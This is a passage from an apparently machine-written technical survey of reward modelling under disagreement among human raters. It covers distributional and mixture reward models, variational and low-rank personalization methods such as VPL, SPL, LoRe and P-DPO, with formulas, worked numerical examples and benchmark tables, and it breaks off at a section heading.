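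On RewardBench, a test of whether reward models prefer the better of two answers, this model scored 91.2, against 90.8 for a similar model with a single score per attribute. Dorka also trained one policy on the average score and another on a formula that weighs low scores more heavily. The two had similar average scores, but the second had better low quantiles. However, Dorka graded both policies with the same reward model used to train them, and nobody compared its spreads with repeated human ratings. The model also combines attributes by averaging their quantiles, which hides conflicts between them. At equal weights, an answer certain to score 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.1 for safety gets a combined score of 0.5 with no spread.

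Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, use the technique behind many image generators to avoid choosing the shape of the spread in advance. In training, they add random noise to real ratings, and a small network learns to predict the noise from the noisy rating and a language model's representation of the prompt and answer. To score a new answer, the network starts from pure noise and removes it in ten steps, which yields one possible score. Repeating this 32 times gives 32 scores, which can form several clusters.

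They compared the samples with repeated human ratings in HelpSteer2, on a scale from 0 to 4. One measure was the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance, in rating points, that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. For helpfulness the distance was 0.80, compared with 1.03 for a baseline that predicts the same overall distribution for every answer. For correctness it was 0.85 compared with 1.02, but the baseline did better on the two other measures of distance. With so few raters per answer, even a perfect model would not reach a distance of zero.

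The samples formed separate clusters for 63% of the answers that had received both low and high helpfulness ratings, but also for 38% of the answers on which raters were within a point of each other. Separate clusters are therefore only weak evidence that raters disagreed. The spread was most useful for deciding when not to trust the model. On one benchmark, setting aside the 30% of decisions with the most overlap between scores raised accuracy on the rest by 5 to 7 points. Subtracting a fraction of the standard deviation from each score to penalize uncertainty improved the choice of best answer by less than 0.4 points.

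### Predicting disagreement from the text

Other researchers drop the preference score and predict only how far people will disagree. Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, trained models on ratings of offensive, hateful and toxic comments. They predicted the variance of each comment's ratings and also an Opposition Index, designed to detect two camps:

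$$2 \cdot \min(P_{\text{low}}, P_{\text{high}}) \cdot (1 - P_{\text{mid}})$$

The three terms are the shares of low, high and middle ratings. An even split between low and high gives 1, while 40% low, 40% high and 20% in the middle gives 0.64. A comment that everyone rates in the middle gets 0.

Predicted and actual variance correlated at about 0.3 to 0.45. The models could distinguish comments with no opposition from those with some, but they predicted about 0.4 when the true index was close to 1. Such comments were rare in training, and a single careless rater can inflate the index. Disagreement also depends partly on the raters' politics and experience, which no model can recover from the comment alone.

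Asking a general-purpose language model to predict disagreement is cheaper because it needs no repeated labels. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) asked models of 8 to 671 billion parameters what share of people would give a particular label. On HelpSteer2's chatbot answers, the best correlation between predicted and actual variance was 0.23. Where people disagreed most, models trained to reason using problems with checkable answers usually did worse than their ordinary counterparts, perhaps because that training rewards finding one right answer. The models date from around the start of 2025, and newer ones may do better.

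Small models fine-tuned on thousands of human labels beat them at predicting variance for hate speech and emotion. On a random sample of HelpSteer2, though, the correlation between the fine-tuned models' predicted variance and the actual variance was close to zero. Disagreement about chatbot answers seems harder to predict from the text than disagreement about hate speech or emotion.

### What comparisons and caution get wrong

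Part of the difficulty lies in the data, because a win rate depends only on the gap between two means relative to their combined spread. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) proves that all the predicted win rates stay the same if a constant is added to every mean, or if every mean and standard deviation is multiplied by the same number. Neither change affects $r^2$ or the ranking of answers by how contested they look. Multiplying does affect the policy, because training weighs the reward against a fixed KL penalty.

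A worse ambiguity arises when a dataset has only two answers per prompt. If A beats B 69% of the time, people may disagree about how good A is but agree about B, or the reverse, and there is no third answer to compare them with. The model has to infer which is the case from similar answers elsewhere in the data.

Fang and colleagues add a second kind of label, which records whether an answer clears a low bar and whether it clears a high one. Suppose the bars are at 0 and 1. If 84% of people think an answer clears the low bar and 50% think it clears the high one, the bell curve must have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. If the shares are 69% and 50%, the mean is still 1 but the standard deviation is 2. The method improved results on four datasets with divided preferences. But the bar labels in those tests came from other reward models and language-model judges, so the scale reflects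 those models' judgments of quality.

Scoring answers cautiously, by a low quantile, can give bad results even when the predicted spread is accurate. In the college-advice example, mentioning the Pell Grant lowers the score by 1 for 80% of users and raises it by 10 for the others. Its 1% quantile is −1, and leaving the grant out scores 0, so cautious scoring omits the grant, as the pooled model does. A low quantile works well when the bottom of the spread represents harm, as it did with the jailbreak prompts, but when the bottom represents people who dislike the style or don't need the information, it trains the policy to prefer answers that nobody objects to.

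A spread also doesn't show who holds which view. Suppose half of users like a short answer and half dislike it, and the same is true of a long answer, so the two spreads are identical. A system could please everyone by giving each person the right length if different halves like each answer, but if the same half likes both, the other half needs something else. The short answer wins 50% of comparisons in either case, so telling the two situations apart requires several judgments from the same person.

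## Reward models that infer hidden groups and user types

To find groups of people with similar tastes, a reward model needs data showing which choices came from the same person. Labeling each choice with an arbitrary ID number for the person who made it is enough, without names or any other details.

### What linked choices reveal

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, describe three situations that produce the same 50–50 split between two answers. Everyone might be choosing at random, the population might contain two equal camps with fixed preferences, or people might have no preference but be required to choose. Personalization would help if there are two camps, but people with no preference need to be asked a better question. Saravanan and colleagues prove that anonymous forced choices can't distinguish these situations, however many a developer collects.

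Asking people the same question twice does separate camps from random choice. Write each choice as +1 or −1, and call a person's average over many repetitions their leaning. The variance of these leanings across people, $\tau$, measures lasting disagreement, and it can be calculated from two rates:

$$\tau = 2\,(D_{\text{different}} - D_{\text{same}})$$

Here $D_{\text{different}}$ is the chance that two people disagree about a pair of answers, and $D_{\text{same}}$ is the chance that one person, shown the same pair twice, chooses differently the second time. In the earlier example of users split evenly between short and long answers, two random people disagree 50% of the time. Each person picks their favoured length 88% of the time, so their two choices differ 2 × 0.88 × 0.12 = 21% of the time, and $\tau$ is 0.58. If everyone chose at random, both rates would be 50% and $\tau$ would be zero.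 The formula assumes that people don't remember their first choice and repeat it, which would make their tastes look more settled than they are. To find out how many people have no preference, the developer also has to offer "no preference" as an option.

Linked choices also improve estimates of what people want on average. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, approximate the pooled win rate as

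$$\sigma(\bar\Delta) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma''(\bar\Delta)\,V$$

where $\bar\Delta$ is the average difference in reward between two answers, $V$ is the variance of that difference across people, and $\sigma''$ is the second derivative of the logistic function. Ordinary DPO uses only the first term. The added term pulls the win rate towards 50% when people differ, so DPO tends to underestimate the average difference. Shirali and colleagues prove that standard estimation methods can't recover $V$ from anonymous data, but that two choices linked to each person are enough. The two choices can even concern different prompts, because a second model learns to predict how often one person would make both. In a simulation with three user types, DPO favoured a middling answer, while the corrected method favoured the answers with the highest average reward.

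Two choices per person give only an approximate correction. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, worked out what an exact ranking by average utility requires. In their setting, each person compares the same two language models several times on the same task. If $\Delta$ is the smallest gap in average utility between any two models, the number of repetitions must grow in proportion to $\log(1/\Delta)$, so each tenfold reduction in the gap adds a fixed number of comparisons per person.

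The limit exists because $d$ choices per person reveal only the first $d$ moments (the mean, the variance and so on) of how win probabilities vary across people. Aiyer and Shao construct two populations that share those moments but have opposite average preferences. Their method reaches the limit with a random number of comparisons per person, averaging between 1 and 2.24 in simulations. Real datasets have few comparisons per person. Chatbot Arena's January 2024 data had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, or fewer than three per user on average, and fewer if only votes on the same task count.

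Shirali and colleagues consider a dataset in which someone from every user type judges every pair. They prove that even with these labels, if there are more than three types, any DPO-like loss that converges to the best policy for the average reward must ignore all pairs on which the types disagree. They avoid this by fitting a reward model for each type and averaging the scores, which requires knowing the types.

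### Fitting a mixture of groups

A mixture model treats the data as coming from $K$ hidden groups, each with its own reward $r_k$. If a share $w_k$ of people belongs to group $k$, the probability of everything that person $h$ chose is

$$P(D_h) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k \prod_{i \in D_h} \sigma\big(r_k(y_i^{+}) - r_k(y_i^{-})\big)$$

where $D_h$ is the person's set of choices, and $y_i^{+}$ and $y_i^{-}$ are the chosen and rejected answers in comparison $i$. The product is inside the sum because the model assumes that one person belongs to one group throughout.

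The more the groups differ, the fewer choices it takes to infer which one a person belongs to. If one of two equally large groups prefers short answers, the other prefers long ones, and members of each pick their preferred length 88% of the time, then someone who picks a short answer once has an 88% chance of belonging to the group that prefers them. After two short choices, the chance is 98%. If members pick their preferred length only 60% of the time, it takes five short choices in a row to reach 88%.

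Fitting a reward model to each group requires knowing who is in it, which in turn depends on the reward models. The expectation-maximization algorithm handles this by alternating between sorting people into groups and fitting the models. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) uses a simple version that starts with several different reward models and assigns each person to the one that makes their choices most probable. It then refits each model to its members' choices with the usual log-loss, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. Other versions give each person partial membership in every group, weighted by the probability that they belong to it. With either approach, a bad starting point can lead to a poor grouping.

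The developer also has to choose the number of groups, $K$. With too few groups, the reward models average over real differences between people. With too many, each reward model has little data, and people may be split up because of chance differences in their choices. Extra groups can always fit the training data at least as well, so developers usually try several values of $K$ and keep the one that best predicts choices left out of training.

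Chakraborty and colleagues knew the right value, because they had GPT-4 play 60 users from two groups with different preferences. After four rounds, the algorithm had placed all of them correctly. They also trained pooled reward models on data with different proportions of the two groups:

| Majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
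| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

Most of the drop in accuracy had already occurred at a ratio of only 2:1, where the pooled model predicted the minority's choices no better than chance.

### Training for the worst-off group

A developer who has a reward model for each group but wants one policy for everyone still needs a rule for combining the rewards. MaxMin-RLHF uses an egalitarian rule, which makes the lowest group's average reward as high as possible:

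$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{k}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r_k(x, y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

In each round, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest average reward under the current policy and updates the policy to raise it. Chakraborty and colleagues tested this on Tülu 2 7B, with GPT-4 judging answers to 50 prompts. On one of three datasets, the trained policy beat the original model 57.5% of the time by the majority's standards and 60.0% by the minority's. A policy trained on a pooled reward with a 10:1 split won 55.1% and 45.1% of the time, respectively. The minority gained 10 to 15 points across the three datasets, with no visible loss to the majority.

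These are useful gains, but the rule depends on comparing one group's reward with another's, and people's choices don't determine that comparison. Adding a constant to all of a group's scores leaves its predicted choices unchanged, yet it can change which group counts as worst off. In the college-advice example, mentioning the Pell Grant is worth −1 to most users and 10 to the students who need it, and leaving it out is worth 0 to everyone, so under the rule the model never mentions it. If leaving it out were instead worth −10 to the students who need it and mentioning it were worth 0, their choices would be the same, but the model would mention the grant in 91% of answers (ignoring the KL penalty).

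Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, only a weighted sum of the groups' rewards gives a ranking that doesn't depend on such arbitrary constants. They recommend the plain average. A developer who prefers the egalitarian rule could measure each group's gain over the starting model, but using that model as the zero point is a judgment about fairness that preference data can't supply.

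### Letting the prompt choose the group

The same person may want a short recipe and a long explanation of a tax form. Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, therefore let the group weights depend on the prompt $x$:

$$P(y^{+} \succ y^{-} \mid x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k(x)\, \sigma\big(r_k(x, y^{+}) - r_k(x, y^{-})\big)$$

MiCRo learns several rewards from ordinary comparisons, without linking choices to people. A small network computes the weights on these rewards, and an extra term in the loss pushes the weights towards equality so that no single reward dominates. For any one pair of answers, the model's likelihood depends only on the overall win rate, which many different sets of groups could produce, so any structure it finds has to come from patterns across prompts and answers. Its groups are not guaranteed to correspond to actual groups of people.

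A second stage connects the rewards to what a user wants, using a small number of comparisons that come with context, such as an instruction or the user's history. For each comparison, the Hedge algorithm raises the weight of rewards that predicted the choice well. If two rewards start with equal weights, and one gave the observed choice a probability of 80% while the other gave it 40%, their new weights are 67% and 33% at the simplest setting. The network then learns to produce the updated weights from the prompt and context.

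With this second stage, MiCRo matched fully supervised methods. But Shen and colleagues built the disagreement in their main training sets from rating criteria. In HelpSteer2, for instance, they left out pairs on which all criteria agreed about which answer was better. The experiment is therefore better evidence that MiCRo can separate standards of quality than that it can separate people.

### Placing people between prototypes

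In a mixture model, a person whose taste lies between two groups still has to belong to one of them. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PAL*, avoid this by giving each person an ideal point, which represents the answer that person would like best. The ideal point is a weighted average of $K$ prototypes $p_k$ that everyone shares, and answers score higher the closer they are to it:

$$a_h = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{hk}\, p_k, \qquad r_h(y) = -\,\lVert f(y) - f(a_h) \rVert^2$$

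Person $h$'s weights $w_{hk}$ are nonnegative and add up to one. Everyone also shares the function $f$, which maps prompts and answers into a space where distance reflects how dissimilar people find them.

Suppose this space has only one dimension, length, with prototypes at 0 for short answers and 4 for long ones. Someone with weights of ¾ and ¼ has an ideal point at 1. The squared distance from that point is 0.25 for an answer at 1.5 and 2.25 for an answer at 2.5. The scores differ by 2, so a logistic function gives this person an 88% chance of picking the shorter answer. In another version of PAL, the prototypes change with the prompt, but each person's weights stay the same.

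Training fits $f$ and the prototypes to everyone's choices together. To add a new person, the developer fits only that person's $K$ weights, which takes little data. Low-rank reward models also describe each user by a similar set of weights. Chen and colleagues set $K$ by testing different values on choices left out of training.

One test of PAL used pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, with labels under which a majority prefers longer summaries and a minority prefers shorter ones. Given ten choices from each new person, the larger version of PAL predicted 91.6% of their other choices. A personalized form of DPO predicted 91.0% of choices by people in its training data, but only 55.3% by new people. The task was easy because length alone determined every preference. On Pick-a-Pic, which records real people's choices between generated images, PAL was 2.5% more accurate than the best earlier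 model while training far fewer parameters.

### Variational preference learning

PAL fits a new person's weights by further training. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) introduced variational preference learning (VPL), which instead trains a network called an encoder to infer a person's taste directly from a few of their choices. VPL represents the taste as a latent variable $z$, an unobserved list of numbers.

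1. A language model turns each prompt and answer into a list of numbers.
2. The encoder reads several comparisons by one person, including which answer won, and combines them with an attention layer, which learns how much to draw on each comparison.
3. It outputs a mean and a variance for each number in $z$, so a person whose choices are ambiguous can get a wide distribution.
4. The system draws a value of $z$ from this distribution.
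5. The reward model combines $z$ with the representation of a new answer and gives that answer a score.

All five parts work with people the system has never met, as long as they answer a few questions. In the tests on UltraFeedback, described below, that meant two to eight comparisons from a fixed survey. Training maximises, averaged over people,

$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(z \mid D_h)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r(y^{+}, z) - r(y^{-}, z)\big)\Big] - \gamma\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(q(z \mid D_h) \,\|\, p(z)\big)$$

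The first term is high when the reward model, given a draw of $z$, predicts the person's choices well. The second term is a penalty with strength $\gamma$, where $q(z \mid D_h)$ is the encoder's distribution for that person and $p(z)$ is a standard normal distribution in every dimension. The penalty discourages the encoder from memorising each person separately. It also keeps the encoder's distributions close to $p(z)$, so that a developer can draw imaginary users from $p(z)$ when training a policy.

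The size of the rewards can vary from person to person, which is another problem for a policy that takes $z$ as an input. If someone always picks the shorter answer, a score gap of 5 fits their choices almost as well as a gap of 50. People with larger gaps would then have more influence on policy training. Poddar and colleagues replace each score with the average probability that the person would prefer that answer to others in the data, which always lies between 0 and 1 and amounts to a Borda count for one person. This change improved results in simulated robot tasks. In such simulations, selecting the most informative questions also halved the number needed for the same performance.

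The language experiments tested only reward models. One dataset had two simulated users who agreed on the best and worst of four kinds of pet but ranked the middle two in opposite orders. For the others, Poddar and colleagues simulated users who each cared about one of the attributes rated in UltraFeedback, a public dataset of answers. With two user types, VPL on Llama 2 7B predicted 76.4% of choices, compared with 47.2% for a pooled model and 49.5% for a distributional one. With four types and the smaller GPT-2, the figures were 61.5%, 53.5% and 52.9%. Poddar and colleagues had removed pairs on which all the users agreed, which leaves a pooled model with little to learn. VPL still did better than the other methods when a quarter of a new user's survey answers were wrong. It matched the pooled model when half were wrong, which made the answers uninformative.

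### When the model ignores the latent variable

VPL can also become equivalent to a pooled model. If the encoder outputs the same standard normal distribution for everyone, the KL penalty is zero and $z$ contains no information about the person. The reward model can still predict many choices from the text of the answers alone, so training may settle on this solution. This is posterior collapse, a known problem in other latent-variable models. In *Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kim and Kim (2026) identified it in preference learning and attributed it to noisy choices that are hard to compress into a few numbers, and to reward models that already get enough information from the text.

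Kim and Kim measured collapse by the share of active units, which are the numbers in $z$ whose mean varies noticeably between people. On UltraFeedback data with four user types, VPL had no active units at any of three penalty strengths, with either a 3- or 8-billion-parameter model. Weakening the penalty a hundredfold didn't help, so the penalty can't be the only cause.

Their remedy, swap-guided preference learning (SPL), starts by inventing an opposite for each person, who makes every choice the other way round. When VPL worked, Kim and Kim had noticed that swapping a person's choices reversed the sign of the encoder's mean but left its variance almost unchanged. SPL encourages this pattern with an extra loss:

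$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 + \cos(\mu, \mu_{\text{swap}})\big) + \tfrac{\eta}{2}\big(1 - \cos(\ell, \ell_{\text{swap}})\big)$$

Here $\mu$ is the list of means, $\ell$ the list of log-variances and $\eta$ a constant. The cosine is 1 for lists that point in the same direction and −1 for opposite ones. The penalty from the first part is 1, its maximum, when the encoder gives both people the same nonzero mean, and 0 when it gives them opposite means.

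SPL then transforms the bell curve into a more flexible shape. It splits the encoder's information about a person into a part that reverses when the choices are swapped and a part that stays the same. The reversing part shifts $z$, and the unchanging part rescales it. $z$ then adjusts the reward model's representation of each answer, and has less influence when the person's taste is unclear.

The results for the model with 8 billion parameters, at the middle penalty strength, were:

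| Method | Accuracy, two user types | Accuracy, four user types | Active units, four types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 62.6% | 57.4% | – |
| Distributional | 62.7% | 57.7% | – |
| VPL | 62.7% | 57.1% | 0% |
| SPL | 63.7% | 62.2% | 96% |

With two user types, VPL had 91% active units but was no more accurate than the pooled model, so avoiding collapse doesn't guarantee better predictions. The pooled model's accuracy of 62.6% is far above the 47.2% that Poddar and colleagues reported for two types, but the figures aren't directly comparable because the two teams used different language models and probably prepared the data differently.

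Kim and Kim also tested the parts of SPL separately on the data with four types. With only the extra loss, the larger model still collapsed, and its accuracy was 57.2%. With only the flexible transformation, it reached 59.1%, and with both, 62.1%. But the transformation also reached 62.1% without the extra loss when $z$ could adjust the representation of each answer. The extra loss therefore seems less essential than the method's name suggests, though the idea of an opposite person still matters because the transformation also uses the swapped choices.

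SPL added less than 2% to training time and still performed well when a quarter of the choices were flipped. It was more sensitive to the number of comparisons each person provided. With only two to four per person, the smaller model's advantage over a pooled model fell from 4.5 points to 1.2.

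## Reward models for individual users built from shared parts

Fitting a separate reward model to each person would avoid pooling altogether, but almost nobody makes enough choices to train one. InstructGPT's reward model learned from rankings on about 33,000 prompts. PRISM, a public dataset, contains about 8,000 chatbot conversations held by 1,500 people from 75 countries, an average of between five and six each. Separate models would also require too much storage and computing. A reward model with 8 billion parameters takes up about 16 gigabytes, so a service with a million users would need 16,000 terabytes of storage and a million training runs.

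Some methods reduce the training needed for each person by training most of the model on everyone's choices and fitting only a small part to each person. That part can be a few weights on shared rewards, an extra input to the policy, or a small change to the network's parameters.

### A table of people and answers

Recommender systems have the same shortage of data, since most customers rate only a few of the films or products on offer. Collaborative filtering fills the gaps by using patterns in other people's ratings. Imagine a table with a row for each person and a column for each answer, where each cell holds the reward that the person gets from the answer. Almost all the cells are empty. If a few underlying factors explain people's tastes, the whole table $P$ is approximately the product of two much smaller ones:

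$$P = WR$$

Each row of $W$ lists how much one person values each factor, and each column of $R$ lists how much of each factor one answer has. A table of 1,000 people and 10,000 answers has 10 million cells, but with five factors, $W$ and $R$ together contain only 55,000 numbers. Such a table is called low-rank. When the data consists of choices instead of ratings, the Bradley-Terry model converts the difference between two cells in a person's row into the probability that the person chooses one answer over the other.

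A film catalogue is a fixed list, but a language model can always write a new answer that has no column in $R$. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaces the columns with a function that computes the factors from the text of any prompt and answer.

### How LoRe works

LoRe (short for low-rank reward modeling) has $K$ shared reward functions, called basis rewards. Person $h$'s reward is a weighted average of them:

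$$r_h(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{hk}\, R_k(x,y), \qquad w_{hk} \ge 0, \quad \sum_{k} w_{hk} = 1$$

Suppose there are two basis rewards, which give answer A the scores (2, 0) and answer B the scores (0, 3). A user with weights (0.8, 0.2) gets a reward of 1.6 from A and 0.6 from B, so they have a 73% chance of choosing A. A user with weights (0.2, 0.8) gets rewards of 0.4 and 2.4, so their chance of choosing A is 12%. A pooled reward model trained equally on both users would wrongly predict 42.5% for both.

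Training fits the basis rewards and everyone's weights together, by minimising

$$\sum_{h} \frac{1}{|D_h|} \sum_{i \in D_h} -\log \sigma\big(r_h(x_i, y_i^{+}) - r_h(x_i, y_i^{-})\big)$$

This is the usual log-loss, averaged within each person's set of choices $D_h$ so that people who made many choices don't dominate. In the experiments, an existing reward model with frozen parameters turned each prompt and answer into 4,096 numbers, and each basis reward was a weighted sum of those numbers. Bose and colleagues tried between 2 and 50 basis rewards and kept the number that best predicted held-out choices.

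For a new person, the developer freezes the basis rewards and fits only the $K$ weights. In the example, if $w$ is the weight on the first basis reward, A's lead over B is $2w - 3(1-w) = 5w - 3$. A newcomer who picks A in seven out of ten such comparisons gets a weight of 0.77. After only one comparison, in which the newcomer picked A, the fitted weight is 1, and one choice is far too little evidence for that.

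The limits on the weights also restrict what LoRe can represent. In the example, it cannot predict more than an 88% chance that a person chooses A, however consistent their taste. Because no weight can be negative, it can represent a person who dislikes what one basis reward favours only if another basis reward favours the opposite.

### LoRe's results

Bose and colleagues compared LoRe with a pooled reward model, VPL and PAL on three datasets. Half of the people in each test were absent from the main training, and the models learned about them from a few choices. The figures are the share of held-out choices that each model predicted correctly, averaged over both halves:

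| Dataset | Users | Pooled | VPL | PAL | LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, most diverse users | 2,000 simulated | 86.4% | 86.5% | 85.7% | 93.8% |
| PersonalLLM, most similar users | 2,000 simulated | 93.2% | 92.4% | 91.7% | 96.0% |
| Reddit summaries | 40 real | 63.7% | 63.1% | 64.1% | 66.5% |
| PRISM | 1,286 real | 62.5% | 61.4% | 64.9% | 71.0% |

The PersonalLLM results are the least informative, because the simulated users were built to fit LoRe's assumption. Each user's preferences were a random weighting of scores from ten existing reward models. Each comparison also paired a user's highest-scoring answer with their lowest-scoring one, which makes the choice easier to predict.

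On the Reddit summaries, which real workers had compared, LoRe beat the pooled model by under 3 points, even though each new person supplied 50 choices. More surprisingly, on PRISM, with fewer than four examples from each new person, LoRe predicted 71.0% of their other choices, compared with 61.0% for the pooled model and 59.0% for PAL. However, Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026) reran LoRe with a smaller language model in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, and it did no better than a pooled model on PersonalLLM or PRISM.

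### Storing a person in the policy's input

LoRe personalizes the reward scores, so a developer still needs a policy that can use them. *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) personalizes the policy directly, with a version of DPO called P-DPO.

A language model converts each piece of text (a token) into a list of numbers before processing it. P-DPO represents each user with ten extra lists, called the user embedding, which it puts in front of the prompt. These lists don't correspond to actual words. Training adjusts each person's embedding, along with the language model, so that the model favours the answers that person chose.

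The two main ways to build each person's embedding are to add a private offset to an embedding shared by everyone, and to take a weighted combination of $K$ shared embeddings. The second, used in LoRe, needs only $K$ weights per person.

P-DPO also trains a generic user, numbered 0, to represent people it knows nothing about. Let $\rho_h(y)$ be the log-ratio from ordinary DPO, $\log[\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)]$, with person $h$'s embedding in the policy's input. The loss for one choice is

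$$-\alpha \log \sigma\big(\beta[\rho_h(y^{+}) - \rho_h(y^{-})]\big) - (1-\alpha)\log \sigma\big(\beta[\rho_0(y^{+}) - \rho_0(y^{-})]\big)$$

The first part is the DPO loss with the person's own embedding. The second part uses the same choice to train the generic embedding, so that embedding learns from everyone's choices. The constant $\alpha$, which Li and colleagues set to 0.5 in their first two experiments, balances the two parts. A new user gets the generic embedding, and the developer can add a written description of the person if one is available.

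In the first experiment, Li and colleagues took ten workers' comparisons of Reddit summaries and relabeled them so that seven workers always preferred the longer summary and three always preferred the shorter one. P-DPO then wrote long summaries for the seven and empty ones for the three. Li and colleagues had predicted this result, and it fits the labels, since an empty summary is the shortest possible. But no real reader who likes short summaries wants an empty one. A policy fitted closely to one person's choices can extend a preference well beyond the examples it came from.

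They also trained P-DPO on PRISM and used GPT-4o to simulate 20 participants. GPT-4o chose P-DPO's answers over those of ordinary DPO in 62% to 66% of 76 comparisons, with ties counted as wins for both sides. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) later tested such models with 530 of the real participants and found that individual embeddings added little to the gains from training on pooled choices.

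### Storing a person in the parameters

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) fine-tunes a large model by freezing each original parameter matrix and adding a trained correction, which is the product of two thin matrices. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has 16.8 million entries, but a correction of rank 8 requires training only 65,536 parameters. A developer can train one set of corrections, called an adapter, for each user and load it when that user sends a request.

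Low-rank rewards (LoRe) and low-rank adaptation (LoRA) apply the low-rank constraint to different things. In LoRe, the table of people and answers is low-rank, so each person's taste is a combination of a few shared ones. In LoRA, the change to a matrix inside the network is low-rank, which has no bearing on how one person's taste relates to another's. Two users' private adapters may have nothing in common, and each still contains millions of numbers. A developer could combine the techniques by using LoRA to train LoRe's basis rewards, and still describe each user by $K$ weights.

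Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF*, connect the users' adapters by sharing one of the two thin matrices. The correction for person $h$ is

$$\Delta_h = S\,T_h$$

where everyone shares $S$ and each person has a private $T_h$. The shared matrix determines the directions in which the reward model can change, and the private one determines how far it moves along them for each person. Everyone's choices help to fit $S$, so each person needs less data. On Reddit summaries, this method predicted 74.7% of choices with Llama 3 8B, compared with 73.3% for the best earlier method. With square matrices, sharing $S$ only halves the storage per person.

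### What each person costs

Private adapters are small compared with a full model but much larger than user weights. The adapters in *SPRInG* (2026), a system that updates its personalization as a user's behaviour changes, take up 6.2 megabytes each. *User as Engram* (2026) stores facts about a person as small local edits to the parameters, which take up 88 kilobytes per person. The other rows in the table below assume two bytes per number, and the table leaves out everything that users share.

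| Stored for each person | Size | For a million people |
|---|---|---|
| Complete reward model, 8 billion parameters | 16 GB | 16,000 TB |
| Private rank-8 adapter, as in *SPRInG* | 6.2 MB | 6.2 TB |
| Local edits, as in *User as Engram* | 88 KB | about 0.1 TB |
| Private ten-token embedding, as in P-DPO | 82 KB | about 0.08 TB |
| Ten user weights, as in LoRe | 20 bytes | 20 MB |

Adapters trained separately for different people have much in common. In *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?*, Sui, Malla and colleagues (2026) found 32 directions in one group's adapters that accounted for 54% to 68% of the changes in other people's adapters, measured by squared size. Random directions accounted for less than 1%.

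Their own system, LINEUP, has a bank of 32 shared adapters. It uses a person's history and the current request to choose and mix four of them, then makes a final correction controlled by eight numbers fitted to that person. LINEUP did better than private adapters on all six tasks in a benchmark of personalized predictions and writing. When predicting how a person would tag films, for example, it was 64.5% accurate, compared with 61.9% for private adapters. For 1,024 users, LINEUP needs 151 megabytes, while private adapters need 8.6 gigabytes. These totals don't include users' histories, which LINEUP needs to choose the shared adapters. The eight numbers contribute little to accuracy, which was still 63.4% without the final correction.

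The methods also differ in fitting time. Lee and colleagues measured 83 to 114 milliseconds per person for methods that fit weights by further training, including LoRe and PAL, and 0.6 milliseconds for their own method, which uses an encoder. For a million people, the first group would take roughly a day or more and the encoder about ten minutes, not counting the time the language model takes to read each person's past choices. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also avoids a separate training run, by updating a small set of personal parameters in a single pass over the person's comparisons.

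### Adding uncertainty to the user weights

A weight fitted to one choice looks just as certain as one fitted to a hundred. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) responds to this problem by using a starting point learned from other users. Variational reward factorization (VRF), a method by Lee and colleagues, instead represents each person by a bell curve in a space of tastes.

An encoder turns each of the person's comparisons into its own bell curve, with a mean $\mu_i$ and variance $\sigma_i^2$ in every dimension. VRF combines them by multiplying the curves together, which gives

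$$\mu_h = \frac{\sum_i \mu_i / \sigma_i^2}{\sum_i 1/\sigma_i^2}, \qquad \sigma_h^2 = \frac{1}{\sum_i 1/\sigma_i^2}$$

Clear comparisons therefore count for more than ambiguous ones, and the person's curve narrows as comparisons accumulate. Contradictory comparisons also narrow it, because the formula for the variance doesn't include the means. Each shared reward also has a bell curve in the same space, and the user weights are larger for rewards whose curves are closer to the person's.

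VRF then makes its predictions less confident when the shared rewards disagree. It treats the gap between two answers as a random quantity, with the mean $m$ and variance $v$ of the basis rewards' gaps under the user's weights, and predicts

$$P(A \succ B) \approx \sigma\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{1 + \pi v/8}}\right)$$

where $\pi$ is the number 3.14. In the earlier example, the two basis rewards put A ahead by 2 and by −3. With weights of (0.8, 0.2), the mean is 1 and the variance is 4, so the predicted chance of choosing A falls from 73% to 65%. This correction doesn't distinguish between a person whose taste is unclear and one who has a settled taste for a mixture, since both may have the same weights.

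On PRISM, VRF correctly predicted 61.8% of choices, slightly more than the 60.1% for a pooled model. The typical gap between a predicted probability and how often the prediction came true was much smaller, at 2.7 percentage points compared with 8.4 for the pooled model. On Reddit summaries, VRF's gap was smaller than the pooled model's when each training user had supplied 100 choices, but slightly larger when they had supplied 150.

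### Making the shared parts readable

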